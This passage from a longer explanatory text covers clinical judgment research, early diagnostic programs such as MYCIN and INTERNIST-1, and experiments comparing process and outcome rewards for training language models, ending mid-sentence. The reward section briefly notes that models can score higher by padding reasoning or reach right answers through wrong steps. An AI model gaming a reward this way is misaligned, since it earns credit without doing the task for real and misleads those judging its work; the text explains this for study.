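The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the psychologist. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate in 72% of comparisons.

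The lens model shows why the gain was so small. On average, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46 and $R_s$ was 0.77. Perfect consistency added about 0.07 to a model's accuracy, but the formulas missed some of the psychologists' valid insight, which lowered accuracy by about 0.05.

Later reviews found similar results. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) reports that earlier reviews found only a slight average gain from replacing judges with models of their judgments, with large differences between studies. One of those reviews, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008), covered 249 judgment tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues analyzed 31 studies and found a larger gain after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in study design. A hospital with ordinary, error-prone records should probably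 expect a gain closer to the smaller one.

A formula that used the hospital diagnoses did much better than the models. It added three of the questionnaire scores, subtracted two others, and reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the most accurate psychologist. Many psychologists had believed that telling psychosis from neurosis depended on complex patterns among the scores that no simple sum could capture.

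But the hospital diagnosis was also an expert judgment, and it may sometimes have been influenced by the questionnaire. Goldberg marks three of the seven groups of patients as uncontaminated, a term for cases where the people who set the reference answer have not seen the test results. The typical psychologist's accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.20 in those groups and between 0.20 and 0.43 in the other four. Some of the psychologists' apparent skill may therefore have arisen because the hospital clinicians had read the same scores.

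### Random weights

Robyn Dawes, who worked with Goldberg in Oregon, at first thought the models succeeded because judges follow sound principles but apply them inconsistently, while a formula applies the same principles consistently. If so, weights taken from an expert should beat random ones. To test this, Dawes had an assistant build 10,000 formulas for each of several tasks. The assistant chose the weights at random and fixed only their direction, so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in a student's favour.

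Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports the average correlation between each kind of prediction and the truth:

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
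| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings by staff, predicted by the admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights on the first two tasks and better on the other two. The models evidently gained little from how much importance the experts gave each cue. They kept the experts' choice of cues and their knowledge of whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes quotes his earlier conclusion with Bernard Corrigan that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at" and then how to add.

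Formulas that weight cues differently tend to rank people in similar ways. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated cues measured on the same scale, the results of $2X + Y$ and $X + 2Y$ have a correlation of 0.80, even though the two formulas give more weight to different cues.

We can see how a formula calculates its answers, but even if they match an expert's verdicts, we can't infer that the expert reasoned the same way. Two doctors could agree on most patients even though one relied mainly on the ECG and the other on the patient's description of the pain. A formula could predict both doctors' verdicts well and still weight the evidence differently from either of them. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic", meaning that they reproduce a person's judgments without necessarily reproducing the mental process behind them.

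Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights only on the psychiatric task, which had 861 patients for 11 cues. The Illinois data covered 90 students and 10 cues. Dawes estimates that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than equal ones. For a rare disease, a hospital may therefore do best with a short list of well-chosen, equally weighted signs, much like the one-point items in the aortic dissection risk score.

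### Doctors who saw more than they could use

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, separates what experts notice from how they combine it. Doctors examined biopsy slides from 193 patients, recorded particular features of each slide, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients had since died, and Einhorn compared the ratings with how long each patient had survived.

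Dawes recounts that the correlations between the doctors' overall ratings and survival were all virtually zero, and some were in the wrong direction. But the features the same doctors had recorded predicted survival when Einhorn combined them in a formula fitted to the survival times. The doctors had seen useful information on the slides but lost it when they reduced what they saw to a single rating.

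A model of these doctors would probably have failed too. If their overall ratings were unrelated to survival, $G$ was probably close to zero, and even a perfectly consistent copy of the ratings would have predicted survival no better. The successful formula combined the doctors' observations with patient outcomes. A developer could do the same today by having radiologists describe what they see in a scan, then weighting each finding by how well it predicts what later happens to patients.

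The result has limits because a severity rating describes the state of the tissue, while survival also depends on age and treatment. A doctor might rate severity well without being able to predict how long someone will live. Still, the features recorded from the same slides predicted survival, so the slides contained usable information about it.

### The weights that experts say they use

Researchers can compare a model of the judge with the expert's own account. They calculate how much weight a doctor gave each cue from the doctor's assessments of dozens of written patient cases. Then they ask the doctor to say how much each cue mattered, often by dividing 100 points among the cues.

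In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies of this kind, most of them outside medicine, and found that people consistently overstated the importance of minor cues and understated how much they relied on a few major ones. John Kirwan and colleagues found that specialists in joint disease could not accurately describe how they assessed rheumatoid arthritis (*Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis*, 1986). A doctor might say he weighs eight signs when two account for nearly all of his decisions.

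These results are consistent with the doubts about verbal reports, but may exaggerate the problem. If sudden pain and back pain nearly always occur together in the test cases, no formula can show which one swayed the doctor. Dividing 100 points is also an unfamiliar task. In experiments by Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty, students who described their own weights badly could often recognise them in a list that included other people's. They seem to have had some insight that the usual question didn't reveal.

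Developers who ask doctors to write out their reasoning for an AI system could, with little extra work, compare those explanations with the doctors' decisions. If a specialist keeps mentioning kidney function but her decisions never change with it, a system trained on her explanations would learn a step that doesn't affect the result.

### Objections from clinicians

Clinicians have long complained that comparisons with formulas are unfair because the researchers choose the cues. Dawes concedes that the comparisons leave out anything a clinician might notice in person but couldn't easily code. The usual reply is that clinicians don't seem to benefit much from richer information. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against formulas when the data included a clinical interview. But those interviews were mostly in psychology, so the finding is weak evidence about a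 doctor who feels for a missing pulse. Where such a sign matters, Einhorn has a better answer, which is to have the doctor record it as an input to the formula.

Some facts are too rare to appear in any formula but decisive when they occur. Meehl himself gave the standard example, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knew that would be right to overrule the formula. But clinicians may believe they have found such exceptions more often than they really have. Dawes argues that people remember the cases in which a clinician beat the formula and forget the rest. He also recalls that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no one had found a clinician who did better overall. Clinicians' errors may be less obvious because clinicians tend to give reasons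 for their judgments.

This objection has more force in medicine than in student admissions. A weak pulse in one arm may completely change the diagnosis of a man with chest pain, and a formula that leaves out this sign will miss the change every time. But well-understood anatomy explains why the sign is decisive, so a hospital can specify in advance that it overrides the formula. Broad permission to overrule the formula on instinct would be harder to defend.

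Critics also object that these studies judge accuracy against weak measures, such as first-year grades or a hospital's diagnosis. Dawes replies that nobody has explained why clinicians should do relatively better on more distant and important outcomes, and that critics had had 25 years to find an example. This is a fair answer to a general defense of clinicians, but it doesn't help a developer whose only measure of truth is other doctors' opinions, because a formula could then score better than clinicians by sharing those doctors' mistakes.

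His defence of correlation as a measure is also less convincing for diagnosis. A university with a fixed number of places only needs to rank its applicants, and correlation reflects ranking well. But an emergency doctor has to decide whether a particular patient needs a scan, and missing a torn aorta does far more harm than scanning a healthy one.

The best-known exception to the models' success came from banking. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% correctly, while models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. The officers were highly skilled and had a reliable criterion, which may be why they did better. But when Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial figures and refitted the models, 72% of the models outperformed the officers they were based on. So whether a model outperforms its judge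 can depend on technical choices unrelated to expertise.

### Pooling many clinicians

Averaging the opinions of several clinicians is another way to remove noise. Suppose that clinician $i$ rates a patient's risk as

$$j_i = t + b + e_i$$

where $t$ is the true risk, $b$ is an error that all the clinicians share and $e_i$ is the clinician's own error. If the individual errors are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $n$ clinicians has an error variance of only $\sigma^2/n$ from this source. The shared error $b$ stays exactly as it was.

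When Goldberg averaged the ratings of his 29 psychologists, the result had an accuracy of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.31 for the typical model of a psychologist. A formula fitted to the average did no better, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. Averaging was more accurate than modeling individual psychologists, but it took more work because every psychologist had to assess every patient.

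Without outcome data, Goldberg saw no dependable way to identify the best clinician, although copying only that person would take less work. A psychologist's consistency had no relationship to their accuracy. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group were about as accurate as the group's model, while models of those who disagreed with it were either much better or much worse.

A developer can get some of the benefit of pooling from ordinary records, even though each patient has usually seen only one or two doctors. A model trained on the decisions of thousands of doctors is fitted to all of them, so one doctor's habits have little influence on it. When several clinicians have judged the same patient, the label should record how they split, because a majority vote would hide their doubt, as it did with the borderline bone marrow cells. For example, if 7 of 20 clinicians would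 scan a patient, the label would be 35%.

### A third target for training

Imitating experts' verdicts with the noise removed differs from both copying their steps and training on outcomes. The developer doesn't need experts to explain their reasoning and doesn't have to wait for patients' outcomes. But the system can learn only what clinicians collectively already do. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's 1965 warning that if the judges share misconceptions about a piece of information, a model of them will weight it wrongly too.

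How much this method would help with torn aortas depends on how many of the cases missed in the Swedish study were individual lapses and how many involved symptoms that would have misled almost any doctor. Researchers could find out by showing the original records to other emergency doctors who do not know the diagnosis.

Training a model on experts' judgments does not always remove their random errors. A formula with 11 weights is too simple to reproduce a psychologist's occasional lapses. A large neural network can represent far more complicated rules, so it may capture the valid insight that Goldberg's formulas lost, but with too few cases it can also memorise individual mistakes. Developers can test for this by training the network on one set of doctors' decisions and checking it against confirmed diagnoses in new patients. This check requires far fewer confirmed diagnoses than training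 on outcomes would.

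## Early programs built to reason like physicians, and their rivals

To diagnose a patient, a doctor has to choose among many diseases and decide what to ask next, which a formula that rates patients on a single scale cannot do. Between 1959 and the mid-1990s, some developers built programs that calculated the diagnosis from the records of past patients. Others wrote down what expert physicians know and tried to build programs that used this knowledge as the physicians do.

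### Logic, then probability

Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted set out the idea of computer diagnosis in the journal *Science* in 1959. They treated diagnosis as logic followed by probability. The logical step used medical knowledge to exclude impossible combinations of diseases and symptoms. For example, if a torn aorta always caused pain, a doctor could rule out a tear in anyone without pain. But few medical facts are that certain, and some tears are in fact painless. Ledley and Lusted therefore used probability to rank the diagnoses that logic left open, and then weighed the value of each possible treatment.

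The probabilities are hard to obtain. Twenty yes-or-no findings can occur in $2^{20}$ combinations, or just over a million, and no hospital has seen enough patients to know how often each disease produces each combination.

### Counting past patients in Leeds

F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, made the problem manageable by assuming that, among patients with the same disease, each finding occurs independently of the others. His program needed to know only how common each disease was and how often patients with that disease had each finding. It combined these numbers using Bayes' theorem:

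$$P(D \mid s_1, \dots, s_n) \propto P(D) \times P(s_1 \mid D) \times \dots \times P(s_n \mid D)$$

Here $D$ is a disease and $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the patient's findings. In de Dombal's first trial, 28% of the patients had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain, which mostly meant that doctors found no cause. If a patient had one finding that occurred in 70% of people with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain, and another that occurred in 60% and 30%, appendicitis would score 0.28 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.118. Non-specific pain would score 0.49 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.029. If these were the only two possibilities, the chance of appendicitis would be 80%.

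No step in this arithmetic corresponds to a doctor recognising a disease or knowing what an appendix does. The calculation is still easy to inspect, since anyone can check the numbers and repeat the multiplication.

De Dombal's team tested the program in 1971 on 304 patients who arrived at a Leeds hospital with sudden abdominal pain. They entered the findings that a registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, had recorded on first seeing the patient, and kept the program's output from the doctors. Surgeons usually established the final diagnosis by operating, which made it a better standard than a second opinion. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 77.0% for registrars and 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. The senior doctors often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

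The errors also had different consequences. The senior doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who had only non-specific pain, and the program did so in 6. It missed one of the 85 cases of appendicitis.

The program's weakness was its fixed list of seven diagnoses, which meant it could not have diagnosed the eight patients who had something else, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. A similar program for chest pain could not diagnose the man with the torn aorta if its developers had left his condition off the list. If they had included it, they would have struggled to find enough confirmed cases of such a rare condition to estimate the numbers.

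De Dombal's independence assumption is also false, because many signs of illness tend to occur together. A later analysis of 6,916 patients with abdominal pain found that a model allowing for interactions between symptoms did significantly better than one assuming independence.

When the Leeds trial grew to 552 patients, the program's accuracy stayed about the same, but the doctors' results improved. The proportion of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4% during the trial, then rose back towards its old level after the trial closed. Taking part seems to have helped the doctors, but the trial could not show whether the benefit came from the computer's output, the standard form on which they recorded findings, or knowing that someone was checking their diagnoses.

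Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested the approach in eight centres with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The accuracy of the doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% before the computer arrived to 65.3% when they could use it. The study was much larger than the Leeds trial, but like that trial, it cannot easily separate the effect of the computer's advice from the effects of everything else that changed with it.

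### A program that followed hypotheses

According to Patel and Cohen's *Clinical Cognition and AI* (2022), the developers of two early programs, the Present Illness Program and INTERNIST-1, deliberately modelled how experts had been found to form and test hypotheses.

The Present Illness Program, which researchers in Boston published in 1976, interviewed patients' doctors about oedema, a swelling caused by retained fluid. It stored each disease as a frame, a template listing its typical findings, the findings that would confirm or exclude it, and the diseases related to it. Psychologists later described illness scripts in similar terms. The program worked in a cycle:

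1. A striking finding triggered one or more frames, which became active hypotheses.
2. Related diseases went on standby, so that a little more evidence could activate them.
3. The program scored each active hypothesis on how well the patient matched the frame and how many of the patient's findings it explained.
4. It asked a question chosen to test the leading hypothesis, and then scored the hypotheses again.

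This resembles what physicians did in the think-aloud recordings, but the program treated all diseases as competing explanations, so it did badly when a patient had more than one. Its developers demonstrated it on sample cases and did not report an accuracy rate that we could compare with the one from Leeds.

### One of MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Its knowledge came from specialists, but its developers did not claim that it thought like them. Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that such a system "need not be a psychological model". They did want it to explain itself, because they expected doctors to accept it more readily if it did.

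MYCIN stored its knowledge as if-then rules. Rule 543 has four conditions:

- The infection that needs treatment is meningitis.
- Only circumstantial evidence is available, so no laboratory has identified the microbe.
- The infection is bacterial.
- The patient is taking corticosteroids.

If all four conditions hold, there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (certainty factor 0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or a third bacterium. Certainty factors range from −1, for a conclusion that is definitely false, to 1, for one that is definitely true.

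The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify the organism, it looked up every rule that could identify one, and each condition in those rules became a new goal. In one consultation, it had to establish whether a patient was taking steroids. Under another rule, patients with normal immunity were not taking them, and under a third, patients without a weakened defence against infection had normal immunity. The program therefore prompted the doctor to enter whether the patient had a weakened defence. A doctor who typed "WHY" saw the rule behind the question, and by typing it again could follow the chain back to Rule 543.

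When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their factors. Another rule gives *E. coli* a factor of 0.2 if an adult with bacterial meningitis is an alcoholic. For an alcoholic patient who also takes steroids, the second rule closes a fifth of the gap that the first left open:

$$0.4 + 0.2 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.52$$

Doubt about a condition weakens the conclusion. If MYCIN assigned a certainty of only 0.8 to the infection being bacterial, and 1 to each of the other conditions, Rule 543 would contribute 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32.

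These numbers are not probabilities, though they look like them. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, explains that the factors in many rules combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. A specialist might give a higher factor to a deadly microbe than to an equally likely but harmless one. A factor of 0.52 cannot be checked by counting patients, the way the Leeds percentages can.

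### MYCIN against the specialists

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN's choice of treatment on ten difficult cases of meningitis. For each case they collected ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, five from specialists on the Stanford faculty, three from people in training and one from the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside specialists judged all the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written any of them. An earlier test had not been blinded, which left room for bias.

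The judges rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the medical student. The best specialist received 50 acceptable ratings (62.5%) to MYCIN's 52, a difference too small to show which was better with only ten cases.

The judges disagreed with one another enough to affect how they rated MYCIN. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges recommended penicillin. The other four would have added a second drug and marked MYCIN's advice as unacceptable.

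Yu and colleagues also checked whether each treatment would have worked against the microbe that doctors eventually identified, a measure that did not depend on opinion. MYCIN's treatments would have worked in all ten cases. So would the treatments the patients actually received, but partly because their doctors prescribed several broad antibiotics at once. In six cases, the doctors used two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

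### Why the rules could not teach

Because MYCIN performed well and could display its rules, its developers expected it to be useful for teaching. William Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students, and found that the rules left out most of what a student needed.

The rules did not include the reasons behind them. One was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, but it left out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that this simple rule puzzled him soon after he joined the project. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for example if a child may die of an infection that only tetracycline will cure.

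When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing their usual steps. This fits the think-aloud research on compressed knowledge. Clancey later called such explanations "post-hoc design rationales", which help people understand and improve a rule but don't prove it correct.

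MYCIN's strategy was even harder to see. It checked whether a patient had meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial, because the rule authors had put the conditions in that order. They were working from general categories to specific ones, but the program did not record this. In other places the order had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. A student who copied the sequence of questions would have learned this arbitrary ordering along with the medical strategy.

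Clancey responded with NEOMYCIN, which separated medical facts from the strategy for using them. It organised diseases into a hierarchy, labelled the relations between them, and expressed its strategy as general rules that mentioned no disease, such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them". If the hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, the program looked up the bacteria labelled as unusual causes and added them to its list of hypotheses. Like a physician, it asked whether the patient had a weakened defence against infection before asking about a low white blood cell count, because the broader question might make the narrower one unnecessary.

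To build NEOMYCIN, Clancey spent many hours with the people who had written MYCIN's rules, working out what each part was for. The new program was easier to explain, but he does not report that it diagnosed more accurately. MYCIN had already performed well without this knowledge. He expected the knowledge to help mainly with teaching, revising the program and handling strange cases, such as an outbreak of fungal meningitis in the San Francisco area after unusual winds carried the organism there from the San Joaquin Valley.

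His distinction would help anyone who grades an AI system's reasoning today. If a system gave the man with chest pain blood thinners before a scan, a reviewer could record whether it lacked knowledge, for example that a tear can resemble a heart attack, or had the knowledge but used a bad strategy, such as treating before ruling out a dangerous alternative.

### INTERNIST-1 and the whole of internal medicine

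INTERNIST-1 copied a particular physician more openly than any of the other programs did. Jack Myers, a prominent internist at the University of Pittsburgh, talked through cases while the computer scientist Harry Pople analysed his logic. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls that Pople wrote his first programs "to emulate my diagnostic process", which led some people to call the project "Jack in the box".

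Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe a collection of more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings, which took 15 person-years to build. Three judgments, each on a short numerical scale, controlled the reasoning:

- Evoking strength is how strongly a finding suggests the disease.
- Frequency is how often patients with the disease have the finding.
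- Import is how important it is to explain the finding, whatever the disease.

The profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, shows how the scoring worked. Suppose a patient has a history of alcoholism, spidery blood vessels on the skin, a raised liver enzyme and jaundice. The first three findings each have an evoking strength of 2, worth 10 points, and jaundice has a strength of 1, worth 4, for a total of 34. The program subtracts 15 because most people with the disease have a fever and this patient does not. It subtracts another 10 for a finding of medium importance that the disease does not explain, which leaves 9.

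After ranking every disease this way, the program treated two diseases as competitors if everything that one left unexplained was also left unexplained by the other. Otherwise, it assumed that the patient might have both. If the leading disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program accepted it. If not, it asked questions to confirm the leader, eliminate weak candidates or separate close ones, depending on how many diseases were near the top.

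This rule let INTERNIST-1 diagnose several illnesses in one patient, which the Present Illness Program did badly, but the rule depended on complete profiles. If the profile for heart attack omitted pain spreading to the back, and the profile for torn aorta omitted a raised troponin, each disease would explain a finding the other did not. The program would then treat them as diseases the man with chest pain might have together, and would never compare them directly.

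Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, with 43 major diagnoses in total. Researchers now test language models on the same kind of difficult case.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses added | 11 | 13 | 13 |

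INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, or 58%, compared with 65% for the hospital doctors and 81% for the experts who discussed the cases. The choice of cases favoured the program, because Miller and colleagues had reviewed 42 and kept only those whose major diagnoses were all in its profiles. It would have done worse on randomly chosen patients.

INTERNIST-1's most common fault, with six instances, was crediting a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it diagnosed a brain disorder caused by liver failure and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to that disorder. But low potassium helps bring on the disorder, so the program should have looked for another cause of the low potassium. Its disease profiles listed causes and effects together without distinguishing them. The program also had no sense of time and could not withdraw a diagnosis when contrary evidence arrived. Physicians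 routinely do what the program could not, so INTERNIST-1 followed Myers's method only in outline, without much of the reasoning that made it work.

### Four programs on the same cases

By the 1990s several diagnostic programs were on sale. In *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994), Eta Berner and colleagues tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a successor to INTERNIST-1. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients. The researchers entered each case into each program using the vocabulary supplied by its developer, and compared the program's ranked list of diagnoses with the experts'.

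The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. The experts judged only 19% to 37% of the suggestions relevant. On average, each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of. These additions are valuable to a doctor who can recognise the good suggestions, but less so to one who relies on the program for that judgement.

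No program was best on every measure. Iliad relied heavily on Bayesian probability, while QMR descended from the attempt to copy Myers. But the programs also differed in which diseases they covered and how much work had gone into them, so their scores may have differed for reasons other than their reasoning strategies.

The earlier trials don't show which approach is better either. De Dombal's program, which scored 91.8%, chose among seven common causes of one complaint. INTERNIST-1, which scored 58%, had to consider hundreds of diseases in cases that a journal had published because they were hard. The difference in scores reflects the tasks at least as much as the methods.

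### Why doctors rarely used them

Poor accuracy explains part of the failure. Miller and colleagues said that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use. But MYCIN did as well as specialists and still never entered routine use, so accuracy in a trial was not enough.

Cost was another obstacle, because MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 ran on large shared research computers that few hospitals had. Yu and colleagues listed cost, legal liability and doctors' willingness to use MYCIN among their unanswered questions.

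Entering the data took time and skill. A user of INTERNIST-1 had to translate the patient's history into its 3,550 approved terms. In one later test of QMR, two physicians familiar with the program each entered the same 154 cases from patients' charts. One obtained the correct diagnosis in 40% of cases and the other in 36%. The Leeds team had found doctors reluctant and ineffective computer users, so they designed their system so that a doctor only had to fill in a form and read a printout in English. Even then, the doctors could not agree what to enter for two of the 304 patients.

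Someone also has to decide when a narrow program applies. *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) began with 1,537 patients who came to the Leeds emergency department apparently with acute abdominal pain. The study excluded 341 (22%) because their pain had lasted more than a week, was incidental to another identifiable condition or was no longer present.

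Upkeep was probably the most persistent problem for programs based on expert knowledge. After 15 person-years of work, INTERNIST-1 covered an estimated 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, and medicine kept changing. Rules were hard to revise safely when nobody had recorded their purpose. De Dombal's method needed less expert time, but its numbers depended on how common each disease was, so a hospital with different patients might need to count its own cases. None of these studies measured how much each obstacle contributed, and even an accurate, cheap and quick program might have failed because doctors did not want it.

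### Faithful explanations and learned systems

When a doctor responded to one of MYCIN's questions by typing "WHY", the program printed the rules it was using. This explanation was faithful because the same rules produced both the question and the explanation. Clancey's work with students shows that a faithful account of a system's steps can still leave out why the steps are medically sound and why the system took them in that order. The same limit applies to any system, including one that learns from data.

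Other lessons from these programs apply less well to language models. Patel and Cohen note that neural networks have largely replaced programs whose steps people could read. A language model has no list of rules to print, so its explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, as MYCIN's were. A model that learns from text also does not need 15 person-years of handwritten profiles, so the labour that held back INTERNIST-1 does not predict how such a model will fare. Patel and Cohen also argue that a program need not replicate the human mind to behave intelligently, and that replicating it may be undesirable because people make mistakes.

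These trials also provide little evidence about whether explanations improve care. MYCIN did well in its evaluation, but the judges saw only its prescriptions, not its explanations.

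## Training experiments that reward steps or answers

The builders of MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 wrote the reasoning steps into their programs. A language model learns its steps in training, and developers influence them mainly through the examples they show it and the results they reward. Since 2022, researchers have trained some copies of a model on good steps and others on right answers, then compared them. Most of these experiments use mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

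### How the two rewards are calculated

Suppose a language model assesses the man with chest pain and concludes that his aorta is torn. It writes four steps, and a process reward model scores each one between 0 and 1:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| The pain began suddenly and spread to his back, which fits a torn aorta | 0.95 |
| His ECG suggests a heart attack but does not rule out a tear | 0.9 |
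| His troponin is high because a tearing aorta releases it | 0.4 |
| He needs a CT scan before anyone gives him blood thinners | 0.9 |

A common way to score the whole chain is to multiply:

$$0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 \approx 0.31$$

If each score is the chance that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, multiplying the scores gives the chance that the chain contains no mistake. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so if the model diagnoses a torn aorta and the CT scan confirms it, the reward is 1 regardless of the step scores.

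Other ways of combining the step scores create other incentives. Averaging gives 0.79 here, which nearly hides the false belief about troponin. Multiplying penalises long reasoning, since ten steps that each score 0.95 give only 0.60. Adding rewards long reasoning, because every extra step raises the total, so a model can score higher by padding.

In the standard design that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe, the process reward model reads the case $x$ and the steps so far, $s_{1:t}$, and produces

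$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model's raw output and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. During training, each step has a label $y_t$, which is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the model pays a penalty of

$$-y_t \ln r_t - (1-y_t)\ln(1-r_t)$$

If an expert marks the troponin step wrong, the loss is 0.51 for a score of 0.4 and 2.30 for a score of 0.9, so confident mistakes change the model most.

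An outcome reward model can have the same design as a process reward model and differ only in its labels. Uesato and colleagues trained their outcome reward model by giving every step the label of the final answer, so all four steps above would count as correct. Their process reward model learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct. Under that rule, the first two steps pass and the last two fail. The advice to scan is sensible, but it fails because it follows a mistake.

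Developers can use these scores to rerank, which means having a model write many solutions and keeping the one that scores best. They can also use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, which changes the model that writes the solutions. The second use requires a much more reliable scorer, because training involves many thousands of attempts and can reinforce whatever the scorer overrates.

### The first experiments in mathematics

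In their 2022 experiment, Uesato and colleagues started every arm from the same 70-billion-parameter model, using 7,118 primary-school problems for training and 1,319 for testing. One copy learned to imitate human-written solutions. Another learned from answers alone by writing 96 solutions to each problem, training on those that reached the right answer, and repeating the cycle.

The researchers counted wrong answers. They also had people read a sample of the solutions with right answers and look for wrong steps.

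| Training | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

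Imitating people's steps barely changed how often the model was right, but it made right answers much less likely to involve a mistake in the steps. One model trained on answers wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total. Answers were much shorter to write, at one to four tokens per problem compared with hundreds for a full solution. The counts of wrong steps are rough because the people reading the solutions often disagreed. The 12.4% in the third row would be 2.1% if both readers had to find a mistake, and 22.8% if one was enough.

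The outcome reward model was surprisingly good at spotting bad steps, though it had learned only from final answers. Its scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels 77%. Uesato's team suspected that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, but warned that the result might be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right number. A diagnosis is often one of a few likely conditions, so a model can reach the right one through many kinds of faulty reasoning. Training a reward model on diagnoses would therefore probably do less to teach it what a sound step looks like.

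The scores also let the system decline the 30% of problems it was least sure of, and its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. A hospital could similarly refer patients to a doctor when a diagnostic system was least sure of its answer.

Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems and about 800,000 step labels, some eighty times as many as Uesato's team had. They used the reward models only to rerank solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the outcome reward model. OpenAI, where they worked, reported that the gap widened when there were more solutions to choose from.

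The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the main result could reflect the choice of data as well as the kind of label. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of reward model were trained on the same solutions, with labels from the large process reward model instead of people. The models trained on step labels still did better. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax" because the method it considered safer also performed better. It also said that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

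### DeepSeek's case for rewarding answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the opposite course in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train an experimental model, R1-Zero, it used one reward for a right answer and another, equally weighted, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Nothing depended on what the reasoning contained. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and the software compared each response's reward $r_i$ with the others:

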